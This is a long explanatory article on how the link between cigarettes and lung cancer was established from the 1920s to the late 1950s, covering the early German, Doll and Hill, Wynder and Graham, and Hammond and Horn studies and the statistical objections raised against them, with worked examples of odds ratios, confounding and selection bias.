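# Tobacco, lung cancer and the Bradford Hill criteria for judging early evidence of harm

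## Lung cancer and cigarettes before 1950

The Bradford Hill criteria are nine features of a statistical link, such as its strength, that people weigh when judging whether one thing causes another. The English statistician Austin Bradford Hill set them out in 1965 and called them viewpoints. They came out of a long argument over whether cigarettes cause lung cancer, a question that doctors and governments had to answer before anyone knew how smoke does its damage. Health agencies and courts still use the list. Artificial intelligence has since raised the same problem of judging early evidence of harm while the mechanism is unknown.

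In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, roughly a fifteenfold increase. Hill and a younger colleague, the physician Richard Doll, took these figures as their starting point in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950). They also quoted death rates that the medical statistician Percy Stocks had adjusted for the growth and ageing of the population. The male rate rose from 1.1 per 100,000 in 1901–20 to 10.6 in 1936–9, and the female rate rose from 0.7 to 2.5. Lung cancer deaths had also increased in Switzerland, Denmark, the United States, Canada and Australia.

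### Was the rise real?

Many doctors doubted that lung cancer had become more common. X-rays and the bronchoscope, a tube for looking into the airways, had made it much easier to find, so doctors might only have stopped recording it as other diseases. Some Danish evidence supported this explanation. *The Increase in Incidence of Carcinoma of the Lung in Denmark* (Clemmesen, Nielsen and Jensen, 1953) describes a comparison that Clemmesen and a colleague made in 1947. The male death rate from lung cancer had tripled, but the Copenhagen tuberculosis station, which examined people routinely, had found nothing close to a matching increase in cases. The two researchers concluded that the disease had not increased as much as the recorded deaths had.

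Stocks disputed the theory that better diagnosis explained the rise in respiratory cancer. He pointed out that over twenty years, certified deaths from the disease had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. If better equipment were producing the rise, certified deaths should have risen faster in those cities. This argument is good but not conclusive, since country doctors could have been catching up from a lower starting point.

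Kennaway and Kennaway (1947), in *A Further Study of the Incidence of Cancer of the Lung*, used 38,418 death certificates of men who had died of cancer of the lung or larynx to examine whether better diagnosis explained the rise in recorded lung cancer. Doctors certified 361 male deaths from lung cancer in 1921 and 5,982 in 1945. If the true number had hardly changed, doctors in 1921 must have put the wrong cause on at least 5,621 certificates. The Kennaways looked for the causes that doctors might have recorded instead. Tumours of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, were too few, and deaths from them had not fallen. Lung abscess killed only about a hundred men a year. Tuberculosis and pneumonia, however, killed so many that their totals could have included thousands of mislabelled cancers, so the search could not establish whether the rise was real.

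Their better evidence came from the deaths of doctors. Doctors died of lung cancer at 129 per cent of the rate for all men of the same ages in 1921–32, and at 125 per cent in 1933–8. They presumably had the best access to diagnosis in the country. If better diagnosis explained the rise in recorded lung cancer, doctors' rate should have been far above other men's in the 1920s, and the gap should then have narrowed as everyone else's diagnosis improved. The gap barely changed, although the two figures rest on only 35 and 56 deaths.

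Stocks (1953), in *Studies of Cancer death rates at Different Ages in England and Wales*, later tried to estimate how much each kind of error had contributed to the recorded increase. Among men born in the same years, he compared deaths from lung cancer with deaths from all other cancers. Between 1925 and 1937 the ratio rose sharply at almost every age, fastest around 1931. Stocks attributed most of that rise to better recognition, after the pathologist Barnard published an influential description of the disease in 1926. But the ratio kept rising after 1937, by 7 or 8 per cent a year among men born since 1890. Sulphonamides and penicillin could not account for this. They kept alive some men who would once have died of pneumonia with an undetected cancer, but even if half of the men saved from pneumonia had been such cases, four-fifths of the increase between 1940 and 1950 would remain. By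 then Clemmesen and colleagues had also come to accept that the increase was partly real. Better record-keeping therefore explained some of the increase, perhaps a good deal of it before 1937, but the rest was a real rise in the disease.

### Polluted air or tobacco

According to the review *Epidemiological science and cancer control*, causes proposed in the 1920s for a real increase in lung cancer included poison gas from the First World War and the influenza pandemic of 1918–19. Stocks thought influenza was an unlikely cause, because a rise in cancers from a single epidemic should have subsided. By the late 1940s the two main explanations left were polluted air (from car exhaust, dust from tarred roads, gasworks, factories and coal fires) and tobacco.

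Before 1950, most people would have suspected air pollution rather than cigarettes as the main cause of lung cancer. Coal tar was already known to cause skin cancer in men who worked with it, and the products of burning coal were more potent than condensed tobacco smoke on the skin of mice. Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, reports that Doll and Hill, both smokers, at first expected tarred roads and exhaust fumes to be more important than cigarettes. Lung cancer death rates were also much higher in towns. In the 1920s, the yearly rate among men aged 60 to 64 was 263 per million in London and 73 per million in rural districts, though better diagnosis in towns might explain part of the difference.

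Coal smoke could hardly explain a disease that rose sharply after the First World War, because smoke in British cities had peaked in the 1880s and then declined, as *Time to re-set our thinking about airways disease* describes. Tarred roads and motor traffic were new enough to fit the timing. But the Kennaways found that men who worked in road dust all day, such as paviours, road sweepers and drivers, had lung cancer death rates only 31 to 67 per cent above the average in 1933–8, a small increase compared with the more than tenfold rise in the whole population. They also doubted that roads added much tar to air that household chimneys had been filling with soot for generations. This evidence did not rule out air pollution as a cause. Gas stokers and coke-oven workers died of lung cancer at nearly three times the average rate, and in 1953 Stocks still listed domestic smoke and motor vehicles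 beside cigarettes as likely causes.

Tobacco, which the New York physician Isaac Adler had raised as a possible cause as early as 1912, fitted the dates better. British consumption rose from 128 million lb in 1924 to 250 million lb in 1946, and the share smoked as cigarettes rose from 56 per cent to over 80 per cent. The Kennaways were cautious about this evidence because the number of wireless licences had followed a very similar curve, and nobody thought that radio caused cancer.

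The tobacco theory also met objections. Professor Saglam of Turkey argued that his countrymen had smoked almost nothing but cigarettes for fifty years, yet lung cancer was increasing there as fast as in countries where people smoked pipes and cigars. *Cancer of the Lung in Relation to Tobacco* answers that no one yet knew how much tobacco it took to produce a given amount of cancer, or how long the effect took to appear. Others noted that smoking had spread fastest among women, while lung cancer had increased most among men. National totals could not settle these objections because they did not show whether the people who got the disease were the people who smoked.

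### The German comparisons

Franz Hermann Müller, a doctoral student in Cologne, sent questionnaires to the relatives of people who had recently died of lung cancer, asking how much the dead person had smoked, as Hothorn and Everitt describe in *Incorporating Prior Knowledge via Bayesian Inference*. He also asked about long exposure to soot, dust, tar and exhaust gases, so he was considering these as possible causes too. The form survives in the online archive German History in Documents and Images, under the title *Fragebogen zu Tabakmissbrauch und Lungenkrebs (1939) und Himmlers Erklärung gegen Alkoholmissbrauch (1937)*. Of 86 men with lung cancer, 3 were non-smokers and 56 were heavy smokers, compared with 14 and 31 of 86 healthy men of the same ages.

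Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger published a similar comparison from Jena in 1943. They wrote to the next of kin of 195 people who had died of lung cancer, and to 700 Jena men aged 53 and 54, close to the average age of the dead. They ended up with 93 male cases and 270 comparison men. Non-smokers made up 3.2 per cent of the cases and 15.9 per cent of the comparison group, while heavy smokers made up 31.2 per cent and 9.3 per cent respectively.

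Few people took notice of these studies, partly because the numbers were small. Each study found only three non-smokers among its cases, so a handful of wrong answers could have changed the result a great deal. The comparison groups were also crude. It is not clear how Müller chose his healthy men, and well over half of the men whom Schairer and Schöniger approached never entered their analysis. If heavy smokers were less willing to fill in a form about smoking, the difference would look larger than it was. A widow trying to remember her husband's habits may also answer differently from a healthy man counting his own cigarettes.

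Because of the war, few doctors in Britain or America were reading new German journals in 1943, and when Doll and Hill reviewed the earlier studies in 1950, they described Müller's but left out the one from Jena. They judged that none of the small studies was conclusive but that all pointed the same way. In *On Being First in Epidemiology*, Stellman (2012) comments on an article by Alfredo Morabia, who disputes Müller's reputation as the author of the first important study, and agrees that Müller's study had little effect on public health.

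### How to compare smokers with non-smokers

To see what a stronger study would need, it helps to have some terms. Two things show an *association* when they occur together more often than chance would explain. Here is an invented town of 20,000 adults, half of them smokers, after ten years:

| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Non-smokers | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

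One in 100 smokers fell ill, compared with one in 1,000 non-smokers. The *relative risk* is the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, so here it is 10. The obvious way to get such a table is a *cohort study*, in which researchers record who smokes and then follow everyone to see who falls ill. That takes years, and in this town researchers would have to follow 20,000 people to observe 110 cancers.

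In a *case-control study*, the researcher instead starts with the 110 patients, picks 110 similar people without the disease, and asks both groups about their past smoking. Of the patients, 100 smoked and 10 did not, which gives odds of 10 to 1. Half the town smokes, so the comparison group should contain about 55 smokers and 55 non-smokers, which gives odds of 1 to 1. The *odds ratio* is the odds of exposure among the sick divided by the odds in the comparison group. Here it is 10, the same as the relative risk, because lung cancer is rare. If half of the smokers and 5 per cent of the non-smokers had fallen ill, the relative risk would still be 10 but the odds ratio would be 19.

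Such a study is quick and cheap, but its result depends heavily on the comparison group. If the researcher picks hospital patients whose own illnesses are partly due to smoking, and 80 of the 110 are smokers, the odds ratio drops from 10 to 3.75, even though the relationship between smoking and lung cancer is the same.

Müller's study and Schairer and Schöniger's Jena study were both case-control studies, so the same odds ratio calculation can be applied to their figures. Comparing smokers with non-smokers, the odds ratio is (83 × 14) / (72 × 3), or 5.4, for Müller's study and 5.7 for the Jena study. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard allowance for chance, runs from about 1.5 to 19 for Müller's study. If six of his cases had been non-smokers instead of three, the odds ratio would have been 2.6. Müller could not have done this calculation himself because, as Thun notes, the methods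 for calculating and interpreting odds ratios were not available even in 1950.

Studying more people reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of a *confounder*, a third factor linked to both the exposure and the disease that can create or distort an association between them. Suppose that city air gives lung cancer to 10 people in 1,000, country air gives it to 1 in 1,000, and smoking has no effect. If nine-tenths of smokers live in the city and nine-tenths of non-smokers live in the country, the rate of lung cancer will be 9.1 per 1,000 among smokers and 1.9 among non-smokers. The relative risk is 4.8, due entirely to the air. A researcher who compared smokers and non-smokers within the city would find no difference. But such comparisons only help with confounders that somebody has thought of and measured.

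A *randomised trial* avoids the problem by using chance to decide who receives the exposure. With enough people, the two groups will be much alike in where they live, what they inherited and everything else, including things nobody has thought to measure. Hill knew the method well, having designed the British randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948.

Nobody could do the same with cigarettes. No decent researcher would order thousands of healthy young people to smoke to see whether it killed them. Even with volunteers, one group would have had to smoke steadily and the other abstain for perhaps thirty years, in a country where most men smoked, and people who switched groups would have made the results harder to interpret. The trial would also have had to be very large, because at the male death rate of the late 1930s, lung cancer killed about one man in 10,000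 each year. Asking smokers to stop would have been kinder, but many would have kept smoking, and the results would still have taken a long time. Researchers therefore had to study people who had chosen for themselves whether to smoke, and who might differ in many other ways.

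## The studies that linked smoking to lung cancer, 1948 to 1958

Doll and Hill planned their first study in 1947, when the evidence against tobacco consisted of national totals and a few small comparisons. They wanted enough patients to show whether people with lung cancer differed from other people in how much they smoked, or in some way that might suggest air pollution as a cause.

### Doll and Hill's hospital patients

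Twenty London hospitals agreed to report the patients they admitted with cancer of the lung, stomach, colon or rectum. Four almoners, the hospital social workers of the time, interviewed these patients using a fixed list of questions. Doll explained in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (2000) that he and Hill included stomach and bowel cancers so they could tell whether anything they found was specific to lung cancer or common to cancers in general.

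For each lung cancer patient, the almoner interviewed a *control*, a patient without cancer who was in the same hospital at about the same time. The control had to be of the same sex and five-year age group. If several people qualified, she chose the first on the ward list who the sister thought was well enough to talk, so she had little chance to favour light smokers. Matching patients by age and sex prevents either factor alone from producing a difference in smoking between the two groups.

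Between April 1948 and October 1949 the hospitals sent in the names of 2,370 patients. Doll and Hill left out people aged 75 or over, whose memories they did not trust, and those whose diagnosis had already changed. Of the remaining 2,140 patients, the almoners did not interview 408, mostly because they had gone home, were too ill or had died, but nobody refused. After Doll had checked the diagnoses against the hospital records, there were 709 lung cancer patients (649 men and 60 women) and 709 controls. A biopsy, an operation or a post-mortem had confirmed the cancer in 489 of the lung cancer patients.

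The two groups were alike in social class, but more of the lung cancer patients came from outside London, because people travelled to the capital for specialist treatment. This difference could not have produced the result, since people in small towns and the country smoked less than Londoners. Doll and Hill also looked separately at 98 lung cancer patients and 98 controls in district hospitals, all from Greater London. Two of the lung cancer patients and nine of the controls had never smoked, while 21 of the lung cancer patients and 11 of the controls smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day.

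Doll and Hill counted as a smoker anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for at least a year. Including people who had smoked only occasionally would have left hardly any non-smokers in Britain. The definition also kept former smokers out of the non-smoking group, which mattered because that group was so small. One man whose hospital notes described him as a non-smoker told the almoner that he had smoked very heavily until a few years before. If ten such men had been counted as non-smokers among the lung cancer patients, with the controls unchanged, the odds ratio for men would have been about 2 instead of 14.

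To find out how far they could trust people's memories, Doll and Hill had 50 of the controls interviewed again at least six months later. The two sets of answers agreed well enough to show general trends and large differences between groups, though they did not match exactly. Random mistakes usually make a real association look weaker. The greater danger was that people with lung cancer might remember differently from everyone else, and a second interview with controls could not test for that.

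### The odds ratio and the dose-response

Two of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 male controls. The odds of having smoked were therefore 647 to 2, or 323.5, among the patients and 622 to 27, or 23.0, among the controls. Dividing 323.5 by 23.0 gives an odds ratio of 14.

Doll and Hill did not calculate this odds ratio. They reported that if smoking and lung cancer were unrelated, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million times. This is very strong evidence of an association, but it does not show that the odds ratio is close to 14. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 59 because the estimate depends heavily on the only two non-smokers among the male patients. Two more such patients would have halved it to 7. Among the women, 41 of the 60 patients and 28 of the 60 controls had smoked, which gives an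 odds ratio of 2.5. Most women of that age had never smoked or had started recently.

The amount that people smoked provides evidence that does not depend on the two non-smokers. If smoking causes lung cancer, heavy smokers should get it more often than light smokers. Doll and Hill classified the men who had smoked by how much they smoked just before they fell ill, or before they gave up, and converted pipe tobacco into cigarettes by weight. Dividing patients by controls in each group, and then dividing by the figure for the lightest smokers, gives these odds ratios:

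| Cigarettes a day | Lung cancer patients | Controls | Patients per control | Odds ratio against lightest smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 33 | 55 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 5–14 | 250 | 293 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 190 | 1.03 | 1.7 |
| 25–49 | 136 | 71 | 1.92 | 3.2 |
| 50 or more | 32 | 13 | 2.46 | 4.1 |

The odds ratio rises at every step. This is a *dose-response*, a pattern in which more exposure goes with more disease. With non-smokers as the baseline, the five figures would be about 8, 12, 14, 26 and 33, but all of them would depend on the same two non-smokers with lung cancer. Doll and Hill obtained still higher estimates, up to 65 for the heaviest smokers, by assuming that their London controls smoked as much as Londoners in general, but they described these as speculative.

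Doll and Hill found that 61.6 per cent of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2 per cent of the smokers among the controls. This was unexpected, because if smoke causes lung cancer, one would expect people who inhale it to be at greater risk. Doll and Hill doubted that the patients had misunderstood the question. They accepted the result for the time being and suggested waiting until the size of the smoke particles that carried the harmful substance was known, since size affects where particles settle in the lung. Four later studies of men found more inhalers among the lung cancer patients.

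### Checking for interviewer bias

The almoners were supposed to know only that a patient had cancer of the lung, stomach or bowel, not which one. But the notification form or a nurse usually revealed the site, and the almoners were unaware of it for only 61 of the 1,732 people they interviewed as cancer patients. An almoner who suspected that tobacco was a cause might have questioned lung cancer patients harder about their smoking, or rounded their answers up.

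A large number of wrong diagnoses made it possible to test whether the almoners' expectations had inflated the smoking histories. At the time of the interview, 209 patients were thought to have lung cancer but turned out not to have it. If the almoners' expectations had inflated the histories, these patients should have looked like heavy smokers too. But 17 per cent of them had never smoked and 8 per cent smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 3 per cent and 25 per cent of the patients who did have lung cancer.

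The 209 patients differed from the true cases in age and sex, so Doll and Hill also calculated how many would fall into each smoking category if they had smoked like the other patients without lung cancer. They expected about 37 non-smokers and 21 people smoking 25 or more a day, and the almoners had recorded 35 and 16. Doll recalled that nobody had planned this test. While keeping his own tally of the interviews, he had noticed that hospitals seldom confirmed the diagnosis when a suspected lung cancer patient was a non-smoker.

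The check is weakened because 147 of the 209 patients came from one hospital, which reported everyone it admitted for bronchoscopy. If the almoners realised that many people on its list would prove not to have cancer, they may have been less inclined to exaggerate those people's smoking. Still, the difference between 8 and 25 per cent is large. The same comparison also makes it less likely that the patients themselves exaggerated. Most of those with cancer did not know they had it, but they knew they had chest trouble. Patients with other respiratory diseases had similar symptoms and did not report unusually heavy smoking.

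Doll and Hill concluded that "smoking is a factor, and an important factor" in producing lung cancer, and by then Doll had given up smoking.

### Wynder and Graham, and the larger study of 1952

Late in 1949 they took their results to Harold Himsworth, the secretary of the Medical Research Council, which had paid for the work. Himsworth advised them to check that the findings were not peculiar to Londoners, so they began interviewing patients in Bristol, Cambridge, Leeds and Newcastle. Meanwhile, Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham published an American study with very similar results.

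Wynder was a medical student with no training in statistics. According to Thun, he became interested in 1948 after watching the post-mortem of a man with lung cancer whose widow said that he had smoked two packs a day. Graham, a well-known chest surgeon and heavy smoker, doubted that the study was needed but let Wynder question his patients and introduced him to surgeons elsewhere. Wynder and Graham collected 684 cases of lung cancer. Of the 605 men with types other than adenocarcinoma, which starts in gland cells, 1.3 per cent were non-smokers, compared with 14.6 per cent of other male hospital patients of similar ages. More than half of the cancer patients smoked over 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19.1 per cent of the others.

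Those percentages give an odds ratio of about 13, although Thun puts it at nearly 7 without showing the calculation. Wynder and Graham defined a non-smoker more loosely than Doll and Hill did, as someone who had averaged less than one cigarette a day over the past twenty years. A man who had quit 21 years earlier would have counted as a non-smoker in their study but as a smoker in Doll and Hill's London study. Wynder and Graham found no association with smoking among the small number of patients with adenocarcinoma.

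Doll and Hill published their London results in September 1950. Their enlarged study, published in 1952, compared 1,465 lung cancer patients with the same number of controls. Among the men, 0.5 per cent of the 1,357 with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 4.5 per cent of the controls. The odds ratio is about 9, lower than the first estimate but well within its confidence interval. The association was evidently not confined to London.

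### Why they turned to a cohort study

Doll remembered that the 1950 paper attracted much less publicity than he and Hill had expected. Most of the senior doctors and cancer researchers who advised the Ministry of Health did not believe that smoking was the cause, and they recommended against publicising the findings for fear of frightening people. Another hospital study of the same kind would probably not have changed their minds, because it would have raised the same doubts about patients' memories and the choice of controls.

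*Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), a British Medical Journal editorial printed in the same issue as Doll and Hill's paper, described memory as the most likely source of error. It said the ideal study would compare lung cancer rates among non-smokers and people who smoked different amounts. That is a cohort study, in which a diagnosis of lung cancer could not influence what people said about their smoking.

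Hill suggested asking British doctors about their smoking because they might take an interest and would be easy to trace, since the law required them to keep their names on a register. In October 1951 he and Doll posted 59,600 short questionnaires and received 41,024 replies, according to *The British Doctors' Study (1951–2001)*, a history of the project. The Registrar General, whose office recorded the country's deaths, then told Hill and Doll whenever a doctor died.

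About 6,000 of the doctors who replied were women, but few of them smoked heavily and lung cancer was rare among them, so the main results concern men. *Mortality in relation to smoking*, the report on the first twenty years, lists 34,440 men who gave usable answers, about 69 per cent of those alive when the forms went out. The men who did not reply may have been sicker or smoked more than those who did, and critics later emphasised this.

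Within two and a half years, enough doctors had died of lung cancer for Doll and Hill to publish a preliminary report, in 1954. The deaths were concentrated among cigarette smokers, especially the heaviest, as they had predicted. The fuller report of 1956 covered about four and a half years and 1,714 deaths among men aged 35 or over, 84 of them from lung cancer. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959), the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, gave the annual lung cancer death rates per 100,000 as 7 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers.

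Among the doctors, deaths from coronary thrombosis, a form of heart attack, also rose with the amount smoked. Doll and Hill had expected smoking to matter only for lung cancer and perhaps some cancers of the mouth and throat. In 1950 they had compared patients with diseases other than lung cancer, found no clear differences in smoking, and wrongly concluded that the association seemed specific to lung cancer.

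This also showed that the hospital study's odds ratio of 14 was probably too low. Its controls included patients with heart disease and chronic bronchitis, some of whom were probably ill because they smoked.

### Ratios and differences

Doll and Hill kept the study going. Doll and Hill (1964), in *Mortality in Relation to Smoking*, reported on the first ten years, during which 4,597 of the men and 366 of the women had died. Among the men, they found associations between smoking and seven causes of death. The yearly death rates from lung cancer among men who smoked only cigarettes, and among non-smokers, were:

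| Cigarettes a day | Deaths per 1,000 men a year | Ratio to non-smokers | Extra deaths per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 | 0 |
| 1–14 | 0.57 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 15–24 | 1.39 | 20 | 1.32 |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 32 | 2.20 |

Of the last two columns, the ratio is more useful for judging whether smoking is the cause. A small difference in income or diet might easily raise a death rate by a fifth, but it is much harder to think of one that would multiply it by 32. If smoking accounts for the whole difference in death rates, it caused 97 per cent of lung cancer deaths among the heaviest smokers (2.20 of every 2.27).

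A smoker cannot work out his risk of dying of lung cancer from the ratio alone, however. Among 10,000 men smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day, about 23 died of lung cancer each year. At the non-smokers' rate, fewer than one would have died. The difference, about 22 deaths a year, is what a government needs to work out how many lives are at stake. If the disease had been a hundred times rarer, the same ratio of 32 would have meant about one extra death a year among 50,000 heavy smokers.

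The ratio is also more sensitive to errors in the non-smokers' rate, which is based on very few deaths. If the true rate were 0.14 instead of 0.07, the ratio for the heaviest smokers would fall from 32 to 16, while the number of extra deaths would fall only from 2.20 to 2.13 per 1,000.

### Hammond and Horn's 188,000 men

Doctors are an unusual group, and 84 lung cancer deaths were few to divide among several levels of smoking. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society studied a much larger population. Hammond told Doll that they had started the study to disprove the link between smoking and lung cancer.

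Between January and May 1952, the Society's volunteers in nine states recruited 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69, whom Hammond and Horn followed until the end of October 1955. *Mortality*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1964 report, describes how each volunteer had to get ten men to fill in a questionnaire. This method built a large cohort quickly, but the men were those the volunteers could reach and persuade, not a random sample of Americans.

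During the study 11,870 men died, 448 of them from lung cancer. The death rate from lung cancer was 12.8 per 100,000 a year among men who had never smoked and 127.2 among men who had only ever smoked cigarettes, about ten times as high. To rule out mistaken diagnoses, Hammond and Horn also did a separate analysis of the cases they considered well established, most of them confirmed under the microscope, and left out adenocarcinoma. For these cases, Burney gives a rate of 3.4 among men who had never smoked and 217.3 among men who smoked two packs a day or more, a ratio of 64. That ratio is uncertain because it is based on only 4 deaths among the men who had never smoked and 22 among the heavy smokers.

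Counting all lung cancers together gives larger numbers and so a more reliable dose-response. The rate was 95.2 among men smoking less than half a pack a day, 107.8 at half a pack to a pack, 229.2 at one to two packs and 264.2 above that. The last figure is based on only 27 deaths, but the rate also rose at every step in the well-established cases.

Hammond and Horn had enough men in their study to test whether city air was a confounder by comparing smokers and non-smokers who lived in the same kind of place. The association between smoking and lung cancer remained very strong in both large cities and the countryside. Differences in where smokers lived therefore did not explain the association, though polluted air might still cause some lung cancer.

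Hammond and Horn also counted deaths from all causes and compared smokers with non-smokers using a *mortality ratio*, which adjusts for any age difference between the two groups. They calculated how many smokers of each age would have died at the non-smokers' death rate for that age, and added these numbers to get the expected deaths. The mortality ratio is the actual number of deaths divided by the expected number. Among regular cigarette smokers, they expected 4,651 deaths and observed 7,316, a ratio of 1.6.

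Coronary disease accounted for 52.1 per cent of the 2,665 extra deaths and lung cancer for 13.5 per cent. Smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer far more than the risk of heart disease, but heart disease was so common that a modest increase in risk led to almost four times as many extra deaths. The age adjustment did not remove other differences between smokers and non-smokers, such as income, drinking or heredity, so tobacco may not have caused all the extra deaths.

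### What each design can rule out

The cohort study of British doctors removed the main doubt about the hospital interviews. The doctors described their smoking before anyone knew which of them would die of lung cancer, so neither memories distorted by illness nor an interviewer's suspicions can explain why the smokers died of it more often. The researchers also did not need to choose hospital controls.

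The use of hospital patients as controls may partly explain why the case-control studies gave a lower figure than the cohort studies. By 1964, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the combined odds ratio from 25 case-control studies was 5.4, while the combined mortality ratio from seven cohorts was 10.8. Controls with smoking-related diseases would lower the odds ratio, though the studies also differed in how they defined a smoker. Only the cohort studies could measure death rates directly, and a hospital study limited to lung cancer could not have shown the excess deaths from heart disease among smokers.

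The hospital studies helped address two other doubts about the cohort studies. About three in ten of the male doctors did not send back a usable questionnaire, and healthy non-smokers might have been especially willing to reply. No patient in the 1950 study refused an interview, so reluctance to take part could not have produced that result, although illness and early discharge kept many patients out. In a cohort study that relies on death certificates, a doctor might also be more likely to write "lung cancer" for a man he knew to be a heavy smoker. Hammond and Horn had to collect microscopic evidence separately to deal with this problem, whereas Doll and Hill had checked their hospital patients' diagnoses in hospital records.

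The early cohort studies were also too short to show by themselves that smoking came before the disease. A doctor who died in 1953 could already have had a tumour when he filled in his questionnaire in 1951. The hospital interviews covered patients' whole smoking histories, and the patients had always started smoking before their first symptoms, usually decades before.

None of these errors alone could therefore explain both sets of results. But neither design could rule out a confounder that nobody had measured. Doll and Hill wrote in 1950 that they could not think of a common cause that would lead someone to take up smoking and also produce lung cancer 20 to 50 years later. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher soon proposed the smoker's genes as such a cause.

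## Objections from statisticians and cigarette companies, 1953 to 1962

Besides Fisher's gene hypothesis, statisticians raised several other objections during the 1950s. Most concerned how researchers had chosen and questioned the people they studied. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, was the most persistent critic on these points. He had worked out his first objection before anyone published a large study of smoking.

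### Hospital patients as a distorted sample

*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) showed that two unrelated diseases can appear associated among hospital patients. Someone with two diseases has two reasons to go into hospital, so people with both are overrepresented among hospital patients.

Suppose that 10 per cent of people have gallbladder disease, whether or not they also have diabetes or a hernia. Gallbladder disease sends a fifth of its sufferers to hospital, diabetes a tenth and a hernia half, each independently of the others. For 1,000 people with diabetes and 1,000 with a hernia, these invented figures give:

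| | With gallbladder disease | Without | Share with gallbladder disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with diabetes | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Everyone with a hernia | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Diabetes patients in hospital | 28 | 90 | 24% |
| Hernia patients in hospital | 60 | 450 | 12% |

A researcher who used the hernia patients as controls would get an odds ratio of (28 × 450) / (90 × 60), or 2.3, when the true figure is 1. In general, the hospital odds ratio is the true one multiplied by (a × d) / (b × c), where a and b are the chances that exposed and unexposed people with the disease enter hospital, and c and d are the same chances for the controls. The distortion disappears if exposure changes the chance of admission by the same factor in both groups.

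Berkson's bias is real, and epidemiologists still teach it. But Kraus argued in 1954, in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic*, that it could not explain the smoking results because smoking, unlike gallbladder disease, does not in itself send anyone to hospital. A smoker with lung cancer goes in because of the cancer, as a non-smoker with lung cancer does.

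Kraus also considered controls whose own illnesses were partly due to smoking. Such controls could completely hide a real association, but they could create a false one only if smoking protected people against the control diseases, which nobody thought likely.

Lilienfeld was more cautious in his 1957 paper, *Epidemiological Methods and Inferences in Studies of Noninfectious Diseases*. He pointed out that even though blue eyes do not send anyone to hospital, they could appear to be associated with a disease if blue-eyed people in some town were mostly poor and poverty affected who went to hospital. He recommended calculating how much selection would be needed to produce an observed association. For selection alone to produce Doll and Hill's odds ratio of 14, smokers with lung cancer would have to be 14 times as likely to reach hospital as non-smokers with the same disease, assuming smoking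 did not affect the admission of controls.

Doll and Hill had found no clear difference in smoking between control patients with different diseases, so no single disease group was making the controls look like light smokers. The later cohort studies used no hospital patients and still found a strong association between smoking and lung cancer.

### Memory and interviewers

The objection that patients misremember, or that interviewers lead them, was also reasonable. To test it, Doll and Hill looked at the patients whom doctors had wrongly suspected of having lung cancer. They also analysed separately the results from each of the four almoners who did the interviews. Three had found highly significant differences between lung cancer patients and the others. The fourth, who fell ill after seeing only 46 lung cancer patients, had found a difference in the same direction. One biased interviewer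 therefore could not have produced the result, although four who shared the same suspicion might have.

Critics also complained that people's estimates of their smoking were crude. A man who smokes 20 cigarettes down to a short butt may take in as much smoke as a man who throws away 60 half-smoked ones. But Lilienfeld noted that random errors of this kind tend to hide an association. The cohort studies settled the more serious worry that illness or an interviewer had changed people's answers.

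### Who joined the cohort studies

In 1955 Berkson argued that people's choices about whether to join a cohort study could have produced the results. Among men aged 50 to 54, the death rate in Hammond and Horn's study was 837 per 100,000, compared with 1,206 in the official American statistics. The study also seemed to include too many non-smokers.

The low death rate suggested that many seriously ill men had stayed out of the study. If ill smokers and ill non-smokers stayed out equally, this would matter little unless healthy smokers also refused, perhaps because they disliked the study's purpose, while nearly all healthy non-smokers joined. The few ill smokers who took part would then make up too large a share of the smokers in the study, and their early deaths would make smoking look dangerous even if it were harmless.

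Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations into an Association between Smoking*, put numbers to this argument. He assumed that smoking had no effect on death, that 80 per cent of men smoked, and that 99 per cent of healthy non-smokers but only 65 per cent of healthy smokers had agreed to take part. At ages 50 to 54, selection alone then made the smokers' death rate from all causes 19 per cent higher than the non-smokers'. For lung cancer he compared the false excess with the excess that Hammond and Horn had found:

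| Age | Excess that selection could produce | Excess among cigarette smokers in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 24% | 676% |
| 55–59 | 17% | 367% |
| 60–64 | 52% | 1,647% |
| 65–69 | 28% | 180% |

The first three figures in the last column are uncertain because few men under 65 had died of lung cancer, but they are still far too large for selection to explain. Under Korteweg's assumptions, the smokers' rate could be at most 1.52 times the non-smokers' rate (0.99 / 0.65), even if every death came from a man who was already ill when he joined. Selection could produce an excess of 676 per cent only if fewer than 13 per cent of healthy smokers had taken part. Refusals on that scale would also have produced large false excesses for other diseases. For causes of death other than cancer and coronary disease, Korteweg's model already gave smokers a larger excess than Hammond and Horn had observed,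 which suggests that he had assumed too many refusals.

If the association between smoking and lung cancer came from men who were already dying when they joined a study, it should shrink as the study goes on, because those men die early. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959), a long reply to the critics, the American statistician Jerome Cornfield, Haenszel and four other colleagues pointed out that the association had been stronger in the later part of the American study than in the early part (recounted in Zwahlen, 2009, *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*).

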